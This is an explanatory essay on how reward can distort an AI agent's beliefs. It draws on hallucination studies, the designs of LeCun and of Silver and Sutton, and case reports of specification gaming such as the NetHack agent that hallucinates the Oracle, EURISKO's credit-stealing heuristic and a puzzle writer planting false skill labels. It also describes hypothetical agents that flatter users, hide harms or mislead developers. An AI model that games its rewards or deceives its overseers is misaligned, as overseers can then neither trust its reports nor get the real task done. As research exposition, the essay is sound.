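Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues then had 290 people listen for a tone in noise and rate their confidence. They varied how often there was a tone and, separately, how often answering "yes" earned a bonus. Both changed people's answers. A tone on the previous trial also made people more confident that they were hearing one now, while a previous reward mostly changed how readily they said "yes" at a given level of confidence. Paying people to report tones changed their reports much more than their perception, though a change in the bonus also shifted confidence slightly over a block of trials.

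#### When the sensory error is wrong

In people prone to hallucinations, the previous tone had a stronger effect on both answers and confidence, but the effect of reward was no different. The model reproduced this pattern when Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues added a constant amount to the dopamine signal in its sensory region. They did not measure dopamine in these 290 people, but *A Perceptual Inference Mechanism for Hallucinations Linked to Striatal Dopamine* (Cassidy and colleagues, 2018) provides some evidence for the link. Unmedicated patients with schizophrenia who had auditory hallucinations perceived the length of tones as closer to what they expected, and this bias was related to excess dopamine function.

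If this account is right, a hallucination can come from a fault in the sensory learning signal itself, with no help from reward. Suppose the tethered worker's error always reads 0.1 too high:

$$p \leftarrow p + 0.3\,(o - p + 0.1)$$

$p$ never settles below 10%, however many payslips arrive without a raise. Keeping reward out of the world model removes one source of false belief, but the error signal also has to be accurate.

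#### How separate the two errors are

The brain may not keep the two errors fully separate. *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability* (Buck, Iigaya and Horga, 2025) considers someone in a noisy subway station who thinks they hear their name. Their sensory expectation is how likely it is that anyone would call them, and their reward expectation is how desirable it would be to conclude that someone had. In the model, the sensory expectation affects what the person hears, while the reward expectation affects only what they decide.

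Buck and colleagues then simulated different faults to see which produced two known signs of hallucination, reporting more sounds and being more confident in false reports. One of four faults in reward learning alone produced both signs, as did two of four matching faults in sensory learning alone. A hybrid fault, in which the simulated person learned fastest when a sound was present and brought a reward, also produced both. These simulations favour a fault in sensory learning only modestly, and the hybrid would let reward affect what people come to expect.

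Ferrari and colleagues report that dopamine-related activity in the human ventral striatum may change when a reward is of an unexpected type, even if it is worth the same as the expected one. The reward region may therefore carry sensory errors as well, which would be another kind of overlap. For an AI designer, where the signals travel matters less than which beliefs each one can change, and the evidence from people listening for tones broadly supports Byrnes on the latter.

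### Confirmation bias in reward learning

A learner can weigh feedback unfairly even when it is accurate and arrives every time. In a common experiment, people choose between two options that work like slot machines, then see what each would have paid. Several studies have found that people learn more from results that support their choice than from results that count against it. Lefebvre, Summerfield and Bogacz (2022) simulated how this bias affects a learner in *A Normative Account of Confirmation Bias During Reinforcement Learning*.

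Let $V$ be the learner's estimate of how often a machine pays, and $\delta$ the difference between the latest payout (1 or 0) and $V$. The learner uses two rates:

$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases}\alpha_C\,\delta & \text{if the result supports the choice}\\ \alpha_D\,\delta & \text{if it counts against the choice}\end{cases}$$

Bias means that $\alpha_C$ is larger than $\alpha_D$. For a learner that always picks its favourite machine, the estimate for that machine settles around

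$$V = \frac{bp}{bp + (1-p)}, \qquad b = \frac{\alpha_C}{\alpha_D}$$

where $p$ is now the machine's true chance of paying. With rates of 0.35 and 0.15, a machine that pays 65% of the time looks as if it pays about 80%. The learner also underestimates the worse machine, so the difference between them looks larger than it is.

This error can increase a learner's earnings when its choices are partly random, because exaggerating the difference between the machines makes it pick the better one more often. In the simulations, the biased learner earned 1.6% to 5.5% more than one that tracked the true averages, depending on the amount of randomness. With no randomness, the accurate learner earned about 0.2% more.

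A stronger bias can trap the learner in a false belief that the worse machine is better. For a learner that always picks its favourite, Lefebvre and colleagues derive the critical ratio

$$b_{\text{crit}} = \sqrt{\frac{1/p_- - 1}{1/p_+ - 1}}$$

where $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the chances that the better and worse machines pay. If these are 60% and 40%, the trap appears once the learner weighs supportive results more than 1.5 times as heavily as unwelcome ones. If they are 80% and 20%, the ratio has to exceed 4. A run of luck can still free a trapped learner, but in one simulation that took about 500 trials.

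The estimates in these experiments belong to a value function, but they are also beliefs about the world, because a machine's value here is its chance of paying. A designer who tried many settings of $\alpha_C$ and $\alpha_D$ and kept the most profitable would often end up with an agent that holds false beliefs. Reward would have distorted those beliefs through the choice of learning rule. To prevent this, designers would also have to judge the world model's learning rule by how accurate it makes the model, not by how much the agent earns.

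It is less certain how biased people are. Ni, Sun and Li (2023), in *The shadowing effect of initial expectation on learning asymmetry*, note that researchers disagree about the direction of the asymmetry, and argue that the expectations people bring to an experiment partly explain why. A related problem, raised in *Active reinforcement learning versus action bias and hysteresis*, is that unequal learning rates and a habit of repeating one's last action can produce similar behaviour.

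### How desire still reaches belief

Separating the signals would not prevent Ned's second change, keeping his eyes shut, because opening one's eyes is an action and reward is supposed to train actions. If reward also determines where an agent looks, it determines which prediction errors the agent receives.

The tethered worker has the same weakness. After the first payslip, $p$ is 35%, and opening the envelope was unpleasant. Suppose the worker learns to leave later payslips unopened. The update rule still works, but no new error arrives, so $p$ stays at 35%, waiting still seems to be worth 3.5 points, and the worker never looks for another job.

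Selective searching can also make a belief too optimistic. Suppose three colleagues have heard good news about the budget and seven have heard bad news. The worker seeks out the cheerful ones and hears three good reports and one bad. An accurate count of those reports gives 75% good news, although only 30% of the ten colleagues heard good news. A reasoner could correct for how it chose its sources, but it would need an accurate model of its own motives.

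*Backchaining causes wishful thinking* proposes that planning produces this kind of search. A planner works backwards from a goal, looking for steps that would make it possible. It doesn't have to look for reasons why each step might fail, because failure is usually noticeable and the planner can try again. The essay suggests that people treat believing as another step in a plan. They look for one plausible support for a convenient belief, add it to the chain and move on, and they seldom get prompt feedback that the step failed. No experiment supports this hypothesis about how minds evolved, but it explains how motivated reasoning could occur in someone who updates fairly on everything they notice.

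Expectations can also affect how people perceive evidence as it arrives. *Social information creates self-fulfilling prophecies in judgments of pain* deals with cues that carry no information about how painful a stimulus will be. If such cues affect how much pain people feel, learning from experience should still slowly weaken their influence. But with confirmation bias, their influence can persist or even grow.

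An agent could get a separate reward for noticing important things, as Byrnes thinks some sensory areas do, or for gaining information. Either reward would give it a reason to open the envelope. Byrnes also admits that the parts of any agent with separately trained parts may try to trick or hack each other. He hopes developers can give the planning part good motives before it becomes capable enough to undermine the others, but describes the prospect as "a terrifying awful mess". Language models that reason in text have a version of the same problem, which researchers have begun to measure in controlled experiments.

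### LeCun's fixed cost module

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposed an AI architecture with separate modules for beliefs and desires. A perception module estimates the current state of the world from the sensors. An actor proposes a series of actions, and the world model predicts the states they would lead to. A cost module scores those states for "discomfort". The actor looks for the series with the lowest total score, carries out its first step and plans again.

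The world model learns by predicting what it observes, and much of this learning involves no action. LeCun compares this to babies, who learn in their first months that objects don't vanish or teleport. The cost module combines a trainable critic, which learns from stored memories to predict future costs, with a hard-wired intrinsic cost, which measures present discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent as an example of what the intrinsic cost might measure. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be "immutable and not subject to learning" so that the agent's behaviour can't drift.

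Like the brainstem and hypothalamus in Byrnes's account, this would stop an agent from learning to rewrite its own desires, but it wouldn't protect the information those desires depend on. The intrinsic cost depends on the state the agent perceives, so an office robot that mistakes a photograph of a clean floor for the real one would feel no discomfort about the dirt.

LeCun's design also leaves a possible gap between the modules. They are differentiable, which means that the system can calculate how a small change anywhere would affect the cost. If the world model predicts the state $\hat s = f_\theta(s, a)$ and $C$ is its cost, two of these calculations are

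$$\frac{\partial C}{\partial a} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat s}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial a} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\partial C}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial C}{\partial \hat s}\,\frac{\partial f_\theta}{\partial \theta}.$$

The calculation on the left shows how to change the action to get a better outcome, which is planning. The one on the right shows how to change the world model so that it predicts a better outcome from the same action, and training on it would be wishful thinking. LeCun writes that these signals can pass back through the world model and perception "for planning, reasoning, and learning", so a builder would have to block their use in training the world model.

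Keeping reward out of the world model's training may barely reduce performance. *Reward, or the Observation Stream?* describes a test on a simulated jet engine with hidden wear and a layer of dirt that masks it. An agent that learned from reward alone tracked the dirt, because its maintenance decisions depended on the dirt, and discarded information about the wear. A model that learned by prediction did the opposite. When the researchers trained the model on prediction, froze it and then trained the agent's decisions on reward, the agent did as well on the default reward as one trained on reward throughout, and retained more information about the wear. But a frozen model can't learn from new observations, so it would need occasional retraining in a changing world.

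The predictive model in that test was a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), a type LeCun's paper introduced. A JEPA predicts an abstract summary of what comes next instead of every pixel. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) reports that an agent with this type of predictor matched one that reconstructs whole images in Crafter, a game modelled on Minecraft. Predicting summaries lets the model ignore irrelevant detail, but it could also avoid all prediction error by giving every image the same summary, much as the agent blacked out its own view to make prediction easy. LeCun therefore wants training to make the summaries informative as well as predictable.

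### Silver and Sutton's grounded rewards

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) are concerned about rewards that aren't based on what happens in the world. Developers often train language models on the opinions of people who judge an answer before anyone has tried it. An expert might approve a cake recipe without baking it, and would mark down a good idea they didn't appreciate. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from consequences instead, such as whether the person who ate the cake liked it. They call such rewards grounded, and their other examples include exam results, heart rate and measured carbon dioxide.

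Since no single measurement captures everything people want, one proposal is to have a neural network combine several according to the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might use heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. The agent would learn from the measurements moment to moment, with user satisfaction as the top-level goal.

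| Part of the agent | LeCun | Silver and Sutton |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Learns from errors in predicting observations | Learns from errors in predicting consequences, including reward |
| Source of reward or cost | A fixed module that scores the perceived state | A network that combines measurements of the world |
| What can change that source | Nothing, though another module can adjust its emphasis for a task | Feedback from the user |
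| Choice of action | Search for the lowest predicted cost | Reinforcement learning, with planning where useful |

The two proposals treat beliefs similarly. Silver and Sutton's world model also corrects itself when its predictions fail. Its predictions include reward, but overestimating reward brings no benefit. Silver and Sutton argue that without such feedback from the world, an AI would be "an echo chamber of existing human knowledge" and could inherit errors, as an AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago would have inherited animism.

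Byrnes's disagreement with the same school began with an earlier paper, *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. Byrnes replied that this is trivially true of evolution, which did produce perception and language, but he thinks it is mostly false of how brains learn within one lifetime, because so much of that learning comes from other signals. He allowed that the four might count such a mixture as a sophisticated form of reinforcement learning, in which case much of the dispute is about words. In lecture slides, Sutton himself writes that "to know is to predict experience".

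The disagreement about desires is more serious. Byrnes objected to the 2025 proposal in an essay titled *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Grounding a reward in a measurement leaves the agent free to influence the measurement. A fitness agent could persuade its user to strap the step counter to a dog. The step count would be a real observation, the world model would have predicted it correctly, and the reward would still be grounded in the environment. An agent could also raise measured user satisfaction with flattery or by hiding bad news.

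How likely this is depends partly on whether such agents come to aim at reward. In the discussion of the essay, Byrnes thinks whether they do varies with the set-up.

Silver and Sutton's case for safety provides a partial answer. According to The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, they argue that agents in constant contact with the world could notice unintended consequences and adjust, users could correct the reward, and slow real-world processes such as medical trials would limit the pace of change. Because designers will make mistakes, a reward that users can correct has an advantage over a cost module that nobody can change. But correction only works for harms that users notice and report. If the agent has learned to keep users happy by concealing a harm, their feedback will reinforce the concealment.

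Byrnes tentatively suggests giving the part of an AI that chooses its words a separate reward for clear and honest communication. In his example, an AI is inventing a better solar panel and reporting to its developer. If one reward trains everything, the AI may choose its words to advance the invention, for example by misleading a developer who might stop it. The separate reward would not depend on how the solar panel turns out. Byrnes has no specific plan for building this, and someone would still have to judge whether the reports were honest.

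## Case reports from games, robots and simulators

Trained agents have already gamed their measurements much as Byrnes's imagined fitness agent does, mostly in games and simulators where this did little harm. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), by Dharna, Lu and colleagues, collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. Sixteen are new, first-hand accounts from the researchers involved. The other ten come from papers, interviews and online posts.

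Dharna and colleagues found the new accounts by posting a call for stories and asking researchers they knew. The call invited stories of AI that had surprised its creators, "especially if it could be seen as unsafe". A collection made this way can't show how common such failures are, because nobody counted the training runs in which nothing strange happened. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) does report a rate for one odd behaviour, killing the pet that the player starts with in the dungeon game NetHack. Agents trained on the game's own reward killed the pet 99.4% of the time, since doing so earns points and stops the pet from taking kills from the agent. Agents trained on a language model's judgement of good play killed it 33.4% of the time.

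### Scores that leave out the task

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress around the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It scored 20% more than human players on average, even though it caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

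DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which designers add to help an agent learn the steps towards a goal. (In OpenAI's account, the points were simply the game's own scoring.) Shaping can change which policy is best, but one form of it is safe. The designer gives every state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the boat's distance along the course, and rewards each move from $s$ to $s'$ by the change. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the reward for a move is

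$$F(s, s') = \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The targets in the lagoon rewarded the boat again on every lap. If the boat had instead been rewarded for progress along the course and penalized equally for losing ground, circling back to where it started would have given a net reward of zero.

OpenAI reported no fix but suggested having the agent imitate human players, asking people to evaluate its runs, or working out from many similar games what a racing game usually rewards. More accurate beliefs would not have helped, because the boat hit the targets and the game counted them correctly. StarCraft II agents exploited a similar flaw. Their designers rewarded them for damaging enemy units, including their shields, some of which grow back. The agents let the shields recover and then damaged them again, when they could have destroyed the enemy units.

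A Minecraft agent learned a trick that earned it less reward in the long run. Researchers at OpenAI first trained the agent to imitate people in online videos of the game, then used reinforcement learning to teach it harder tasks, rewarding it for obtaining useful items. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory although the player hasn't used any materials to make it. The player can't use the item, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to get the reward for a crafting table this way. Without a real table it couldn't make a wooden pickaxe, one of the easier tools, so it never reached the better rewards that come later.

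The trick didn't appear when the researchers started from a version of the agent that had imitated only the first few minutes of people's games. They hypothesized that this was because that version was already better at gathering materials and making simple tools. Dharna and colleagues add that an agent which often reaches the later rewards has a reason to give up the trick, since the phantom table doesn't help it reach them. An accurate world model might therefore have helped by predicting that the table wouldn't work, but nobody tested this.

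### A claw in front of the camera

In another experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot to grasp objects without writing a reward function for grasping. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the one that came closer to the goal, and the system learned a reward from these choices. Because the person saw the scene from only one angle, the robot learned to put its claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding it. The researchers fixed this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge.

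The robot need not have understood that it was fooling anyone. It began by moving at random, and the evaluator would tend to prefer clips in which the claw happened to pass in front of the object. Repeated preferences of this kind would be enough to train the habit. The evaluator held the false belief, so the robot would still have been rewarded for the pose even if its own beliefs had been corrected.

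Evolutionary search produced a similar result in real hardware. In 2002, Bird and Layzell had a search program connect transistors into an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular wave. One circuit earned a nearly perfect score, but an oscilloscope showed that its frequency was unstable. The circuit was acting as a radio and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals stayed steady during the two milliseconds in which the program scored the circuit. As with the claw, the scoring system measured too little to detect the problem, and a second instrument revealed it.

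### The hallucinated Oracle

Of these reports, the NetHack case comes closest to a trained agent finding a delusion box. The task was to find the Oracle, a character several levels down in a dungeon that the game generates afresh each time. The agent earned 50 points for finding the Oracle and nothing on the way, so most agents never received any reward to learn from.

Klissarov and colleagues added a second reward for playing sensibly. NetHack often prints a short message about what has just happened, such as that a door has opened. They gave the language model Llama 2 pairs of these messages and asked which one suggested better progress. They then trained a reward model $r_\phi$ to match its answers, using

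$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{e^{r_\phi(a)}}{e^{r_\phi(a)} + e^{r_\phi(b)}}.$$

A message that scores two points more than another should thus win about 88% of the time. They ignored the lower-scoring half of the messages and made the reward shrink steeply each time a message recurred in the same game. The agent trained on a weighted sum of the two rewards,

$$0.1\,r_{\text{message}} + 10\,r_{\text{Oracle}}.$$

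It completed the task in about 30% of games, according to the original paper, or 40% in the retelling by Dharna and colleagues. No earlier method had made real progress on this task without learning from human players. But when Klissarov and colleagues looked at how the agent was succeeding, they found that it almost never left the first level. It had learned to do the following:

1. It survives on the first level, often for thousands of turns, until it meets a monster called a yellow mould.
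2. It kills the mould and eats the corpse, which makes its character hallucinate. Monsters on the screen now keep changing their appearance.
3. It finds another monster and avoids attacking it, even if the monster attacks first.
4. It tries to stay alive until the game happens to draw the monster as the Oracle. The program that checks for success goes by this appearance, so it records that the agent has found the Oracle and pays out the reward.

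The agent spares the monster because each extra turn is another chance to win. Suppose, for illustration, that the game chose each turn among 400 appearances with equal probability. After $n$ turns, the chance that the monster had looked like the Oracle at least once would be

$$1 - \left(\frac{399}{400}\right)^n,$$

or 22% after 100 turns and 53% after 300. Killing the monster would end the attempt.

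Ring and Orseau's goal-seeking agent has much the same weakness, because its goal, like the Oracle task, is tested on observations. The hallucination changes what the screen shows of the dungeon, just as the delusion box changes what the agent observes of the world. The NetHack agent had less control, because it couldn't choose what the hallucination would show and had to survive long enough to get lucky. Like Olds's rats, it discovered the trick through trial and error, whereas Ring and Orseau's agents work out in advance what the box will do for them.

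The trick did not depend on the agent being wrong about where it was. While its character hallucinated, the status line at the bottom of the screen showed "Hallu", which was evidence that the monsters' appearance was unreliable. An agent with a perfect world model would know that the real Oracle was still several levels below, but it would also know that eating the mould could earn the points, and might find the trick sooner.

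Klissarov and colleagues fixed the task by counting success only if the agent is not hallucinating. Agents trained on this version found the real Oracle, though less often than the earlier agents had found the imaginary one. The fix resembles Everitt and colleagues' proposals to judge an agent on more than its latest image. It was easy to apply because NetHack's status line reliably shows when the agent is hallucinating, whereas a robot has no such indicator when a photograph is taped over its lens.

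The cause of the behaviour is less clear. Agents trained only on the Oracle reward never found the trick. The reward for sensible play probably made it possible by teaching the agent to survive and fight, although nothing in that reward favoured hallucination. Klissarov and colleagues call this "misalignment by composition", because the bad behaviour came from combining two rewards that didn't produce it separately. They had also altered the game so that agents could eat whatever they carried, which may have made the trick easier to discover.

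The researchers then reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping the meaning almost the same. The agent trained on the resulting reward went down the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle, even though the flawed test was still in place. A flaw in a reward function may therefore go unexploited in one experiment and dominate the agent's behavior in the next, for reasons nobody would have predicted from the instructions.

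### Novelty from flowers and water

Peter Whidden trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a significant reward. To encourage exploration, Whidden rewarded the agent for reaching screens it hadn't seen before. The program kept a set $M$ of shrunken screen images. It rewarded a new screen $x$, and added it to the set, whenever

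$$\min_{y \in M} \lVert x - y \rVert > \tau,$$

which means that $x$ differed from every stored image by more than a threshold $\tau$.

At first this worked, and the agent soon found its way out of the starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the starting town. Whidden found that this spot had animated water and flowers and people walking about, which kept combining into new images. For example, if the water and the flowers each had four frames, and two people could each stand in any of 20 places, there would be $4 \times 4 \times 20 \times 20 = 6{,}400$ possible screens. Whidden raised the threshold so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

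The agent's observations were accurate and the screens really were new, so the problem was the reward for visual difference. Such differences are a practical version of the noise that trapped the entropy-seeking agents but not the information-seeking one. Whidden's remedy was simple, but it could fail in a game where important changes look small. Dharna and colleagues consider replacing the raw image with a description of the scene, such as that flowers are present. They warn that the agent might then look for endless novelty in the descriptions instead.

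### Programs that influenced their own grades

A much older program, EURISKO, had a rule that raised its own rating. Douglas Lenat wrote the program to discover new concepts and new rules of thumb, which he called heuristics. Each had a Worth of up to 1,000. According to the journalist George Johnson, each concept also had a record of its creator. At first this was always Lenat, but increasingly it was the heuristic that had produced the concept.

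Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* confirms a popular story that one of the program's heuristics took credit for the discoveries of others. The heuristic, H59, was one of the first the program created, and it quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat's team couldn't see what was good about it, so they monitored it and found that whenever the program made a valuable new conjecture, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

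This was hard to prevent, because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard. Lenat eventually put a small part of the code where the rest of the program couldn't modify it. LeCun's fixed cost module relies on the same kind of protection, but EURISKO's records needed it as much as its scoring rule did. A heuristic's Worth was supposed to estimate its usefulness, and H59's was false because it depended on a list that H59 could write to. Checking whether EURISKO made fewer discoveries without H59 would have given an estimate that was harder for H59 to alter.

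EURISKO also exploited loopholes in a game of designing fleets of ships, and in this case Lenat was happy with the result. Under the rules, a hit on the crew reduced its number to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100, which was still enough. Lenat admits that such tricks have little to do with real naval warfare, but the goal was to win a tournament, so finding them was part of the task.

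In 2024, Pourcel and colleagues ran into a problem like H59's with ACES, a system that uses language models to write programming puzzles. ACES is designed to fill an archive with puzzles for every combination of ten skills. If each skill is either needed or not, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ combinations. One language model writes a puzzle and its solution for a chosen combination. After the system checks that the code is correct, a second model, the labeller, reads the code and lists the skills the puzzle actually needs.

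In a test that started with only three puzzles in the archive, the first model began to put a comment at the top of its code, listing skills that the code didn't use. The labeller copied the list. Most of the archive filled up, apparently with varied and difficult puzzles, but many were simple scripts with false labels. Pourcel and colleagues fixed this by showing the labeller only the solution, without the comments. The labels improved because the code was harder to fake than the comments.

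Giving an evaluator raw evidence doesn't always prevent reward hacking. Another system, Rainbow Teaming, searched for prompts that would make a language model give unsafe answers. A classifier scored the answers, and the search kept an archive of the prompts whose answers were rated most unsafe. Some prompts were so unusual that the classifier marked safe answers as unsafe, and the archive filled with attacks that didn't work. The researchers replaced the classifier with a judge that compared answers with one another and was harder to fool.

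### Failures that look like progress

In early experiments with StarCraft II, the reward rose during training and the researchers thought their agents were learning to fight. When they watched the agents play, they saw that the agents had learned to leave the area where they controlled their units, at which point the game's built-in AI took over and fought well. Judged by reward alone, the training looked like a success, and the NetHack agent's results looked like a breakthrough for the same reason.

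Case reports include only failures that someone noticed, and the unnoticed ones may be different. A slight bias in a large archive of puzzles is harder to spot than a burning boat going in circles. People can also replay a game and watch it, which is harder to do with current language-model agents that cheat during long tasks. Dharna and colleagues doubt that manual inspection can keep up with the number and variety of exploits that more capable models may find.

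Researchers may notice a failure without learning how it works. In one experiment, a program applied forces to two simulated robots and was supposed to challenge both fairly. Its reward depended on how much better one robot did than the other. The program seemed to increase its reward by pushing one robot much harder, but the researchers never fully established how it told the two apart.

### Where better evidence would have helped

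The table separates the remedy of giving the agent more accurate beliefs, as tethering would, from that of giving better evidence to whoever or whatever assigns the reward. For EURISKO, the "agent" is the heuristic H59 and the reward is its Worth. The answers are judgements based on the accounts, since hardly anyone ran the comparisons that would settle them.

| Case | Would more accurate beliefs have stopped the agent? | Would better evidence for the reward have helped? | What fixed it |
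|---|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | No | No, the score was correct | No reported fix |
| Minecraft agent | Possibly, because the phantom table blocks later rewards | Yes, a check that the agent really crafted the item | Starting from an agent trained on early play |
| Robot claw | No | Yes, a better sense of depth | Visual cues |
| NetHack agent | No | Yes, the hallucination status | Rejecting successes during hallucination |
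| Pokémon agent | No | No, the screens really were new | A higher threshold for novelty |
| EURISKO's H59 | No | Yes, a reliable record of who discovered what | Protected code |
| Puzzle writer | No | Yes, code without misleading comments | Hiding the comments from the labeller |

Better evidence would have helped the reward process in five of the seven cases. Making the reward depend on something the agent can't easily fake extends the idea behind tethering from the agent's world model to its reward. The other two, the boat and the Pokémon agent, needed different reward functions, because theirs already measured what they were written to measure.

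This kind of repair closes only the loophole that someone has found. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away with it forever. After the researchers enclosed the playing area, the hiders learned to push ramps out through its walls, and the seekers learned to ride on boxes to get over the hiders' defences.

None of the seven accounts describes an agent that planned with a learned world model, so they provide little evidence of how well tethering works on the failure it suits best. The collection does include one agent that trained inside such a model. It played the shooting game Doom, and its successful moves depended on the model's mistakes.

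## Proofs and experiments on agents that plan in learned world models

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, trained an agent to play Doom without letting it practise in the real game. The agent has to dodge fireballs shot by monsters on the far side of a room. It earns a point for every time step it survives, up to 2,100 steps, or about a minute. An average above 750 steps over 100 games counts as solving the task.

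The training went as follows:

1. An agent that moved at random played 10,000 games, and the researchers recorded the images and actions.
2. One network learned to compress each image into 64 numbers.
3. A second network, the world model, learned to predict the next 64 numbers from the history and the agent's action. It also learned to predict whether the agent would die.
4. A search program looked for a small controller, with 1,088 adjustable parameters, that survived as long as possible in the game the world model imagined.
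5. The researchers put the best controller into the real game.

The world model learned by predicting the recordings and was not rewarded for forecasting long survival, so it was tethered at least until the recording stopped. In early experiments, the controller still exploited it. The controller learned to move in a way that kept the monsters from firing at all in some imagined games, and when a fireball began to form, it could extinguish it by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in Doom itself. The recordings came from random play, which rarely contains the sequences of moves that a search for high scores will try. The world model's predictions were often wrong on those sequences, and the search kept the controllers that benefited from the errors.

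Ha and Schmidhuber's remedy was to make the imagined game more random, so that a trick relying on one exact imagined response would work less often. Their world model gives probabilities to possible futures, such as a monster firing or not firing, and a temperature setting, $\tau$, controls how evenly it draws from them. In the usual method, a future with probability $p$ gets a new probability proportional to $p^{1/\tau}$. If a monster has a 10% chance of firing at $\tau = 1$, the chance rises to about 16% at $\tau = 1.3$ and falls to about three in ten billion at $\tau = 0.1$.

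| Temperature | Average steps survived in the imagined game | Average steps survived in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

In the real game, an agent that moved at random survived 210 steps on average, and the best entry on a public leaderboard survived 820. *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same experiment, explains that at the lowest temperature the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. The controller could therefore get a near-perfect score in the imagined game without learning to dodge or finding an exploit.

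The imagined score fell with every rise in temperature, so it did not show that 1.15 was the best setting. Ha and Schmidhuber identified the best setting by testing the controllers in the real game.

### Opposite rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines model exploitation as a relation between two transition models. A transition model gives the probability of each possible next state, for every state and action. Let $T$ be the one that governs the world, $\hat T$ the one the agent has learned, and $J_T(\pi)$ the total reward that the policy $\pi$ can expect under $T$. The two models are exploitable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

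$$J_T(\pi) > J_T(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat T}(\pi') > J_{\hat T}(\pi).$$

In words, the world favours one policy and the learned model favours the other. The definition copies the form of an earlier one in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, which keeps the world fixed and compares the true reward function $R^*$ with a stand-in $\tilde R$. Those two are hackable if

$$J_{R^*}(\pi) > J_{R^*}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi).$$

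A small change in what people care about can create such a reversal. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, while the stand-in gives 1 point for each room. The stand-in loses detail but never reverses a ranking. But if the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the other two rooms (3 versus 2.5), yet the stand-in scores it lower (1 versus 2).

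Both definitions are strict, because a single reversed pair is enough, even if no agent would ever encounter it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* says that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test for whether hacking actually occurs. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and a stand-in reward that correlates with the true reward when the agent follows that policy. Reward hacking occurs when training on the stand-in produces a policy with less true reward than the base policy. A similar test for model exploitation would compare the Doom controllers with random play, and the two trained at the lowest temperatures would fail by scoring slightly below it.

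### One real trial of a bad plan

Suppose the office robot can deal with a coffee stain in two ways. Plan A is to mop it, which is worth 8 points both in the robot's world model and in the real world. Plan B is to wipe it quickly with a dry cloth, which is worth 9 in the model but only 2 in the real world, because it smears the coffee.

If the robot only plans, it chooses B. Planning for longer doesn't help, because every further calculation uses the same model. The robot gets 2 points' worth of cleaning from each stain when it could have had 8.

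Now let the robot learn from one real trial of B. The camera shows a smear, and the outcome is 7 points worse than the model predicted. If the model moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards what happened, its new value for B is

$$9 - 7\alpha,$$

which is below 8 whenever $\alpha$ is more than one seventh. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the value drops to 5.5, and the robot mops from then on.

Suppose instead that glare on the lens makes the smear look like clean floor, so the trial appears to be worth 9. The observation matches the prediction, the error is zero, and the robot keeps wiping. Repeating the trial only adds false support for the plan. The NetHack agent that Dharna and colleagues describe benefited from a similar false observation when its hallucinating character saw a monster as the Oracle.

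The reward function can also be wrong even when the camera is accurate. If the function checks for dark stains, it may give the pale smear 9 points. The model then learns to predict both the smear and the 9 points correctly.

| What happens | Value of B in the model | Plan for the next stain | Real worth of cleaning ten stains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot only plans | 9 | B | 20 |
| One honest trial, with $\alpha = 0.5$ | 5.5 | A | 74 |
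| The camera makes every trial look worth 9 | 9 | B | 20 |
| The reward function gives the smear 9 | 9 | B | 20 |

A perfect model would have earned 80, so the honest trial cost 6 points.

### Why reversals are nearly unavoidable

A model can rank every simple plan correctly and still be exploitable if the agent can choose between plans at random. Suppose three plans are really worth 10, 9 and 0, and a model values them at 10, 1 and 0, which puts them in the right order. A policy that tosses a coin between the best and worst plans is worth 5 on average, both in the model and in the world. The model therefore ranks the coin toss above the middle plan, even though the middle plan is really worth 9.

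*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a general version of this for any set of policies that contains some policy and all sufficiently small adjustments to its action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. In the proof, if a small adjustment raises a policy's value in the world and lowers it in the model, the policies before and after the adjustment form a reversed pair. If no such adjustment exists for any policy, the two rankings must be the same.

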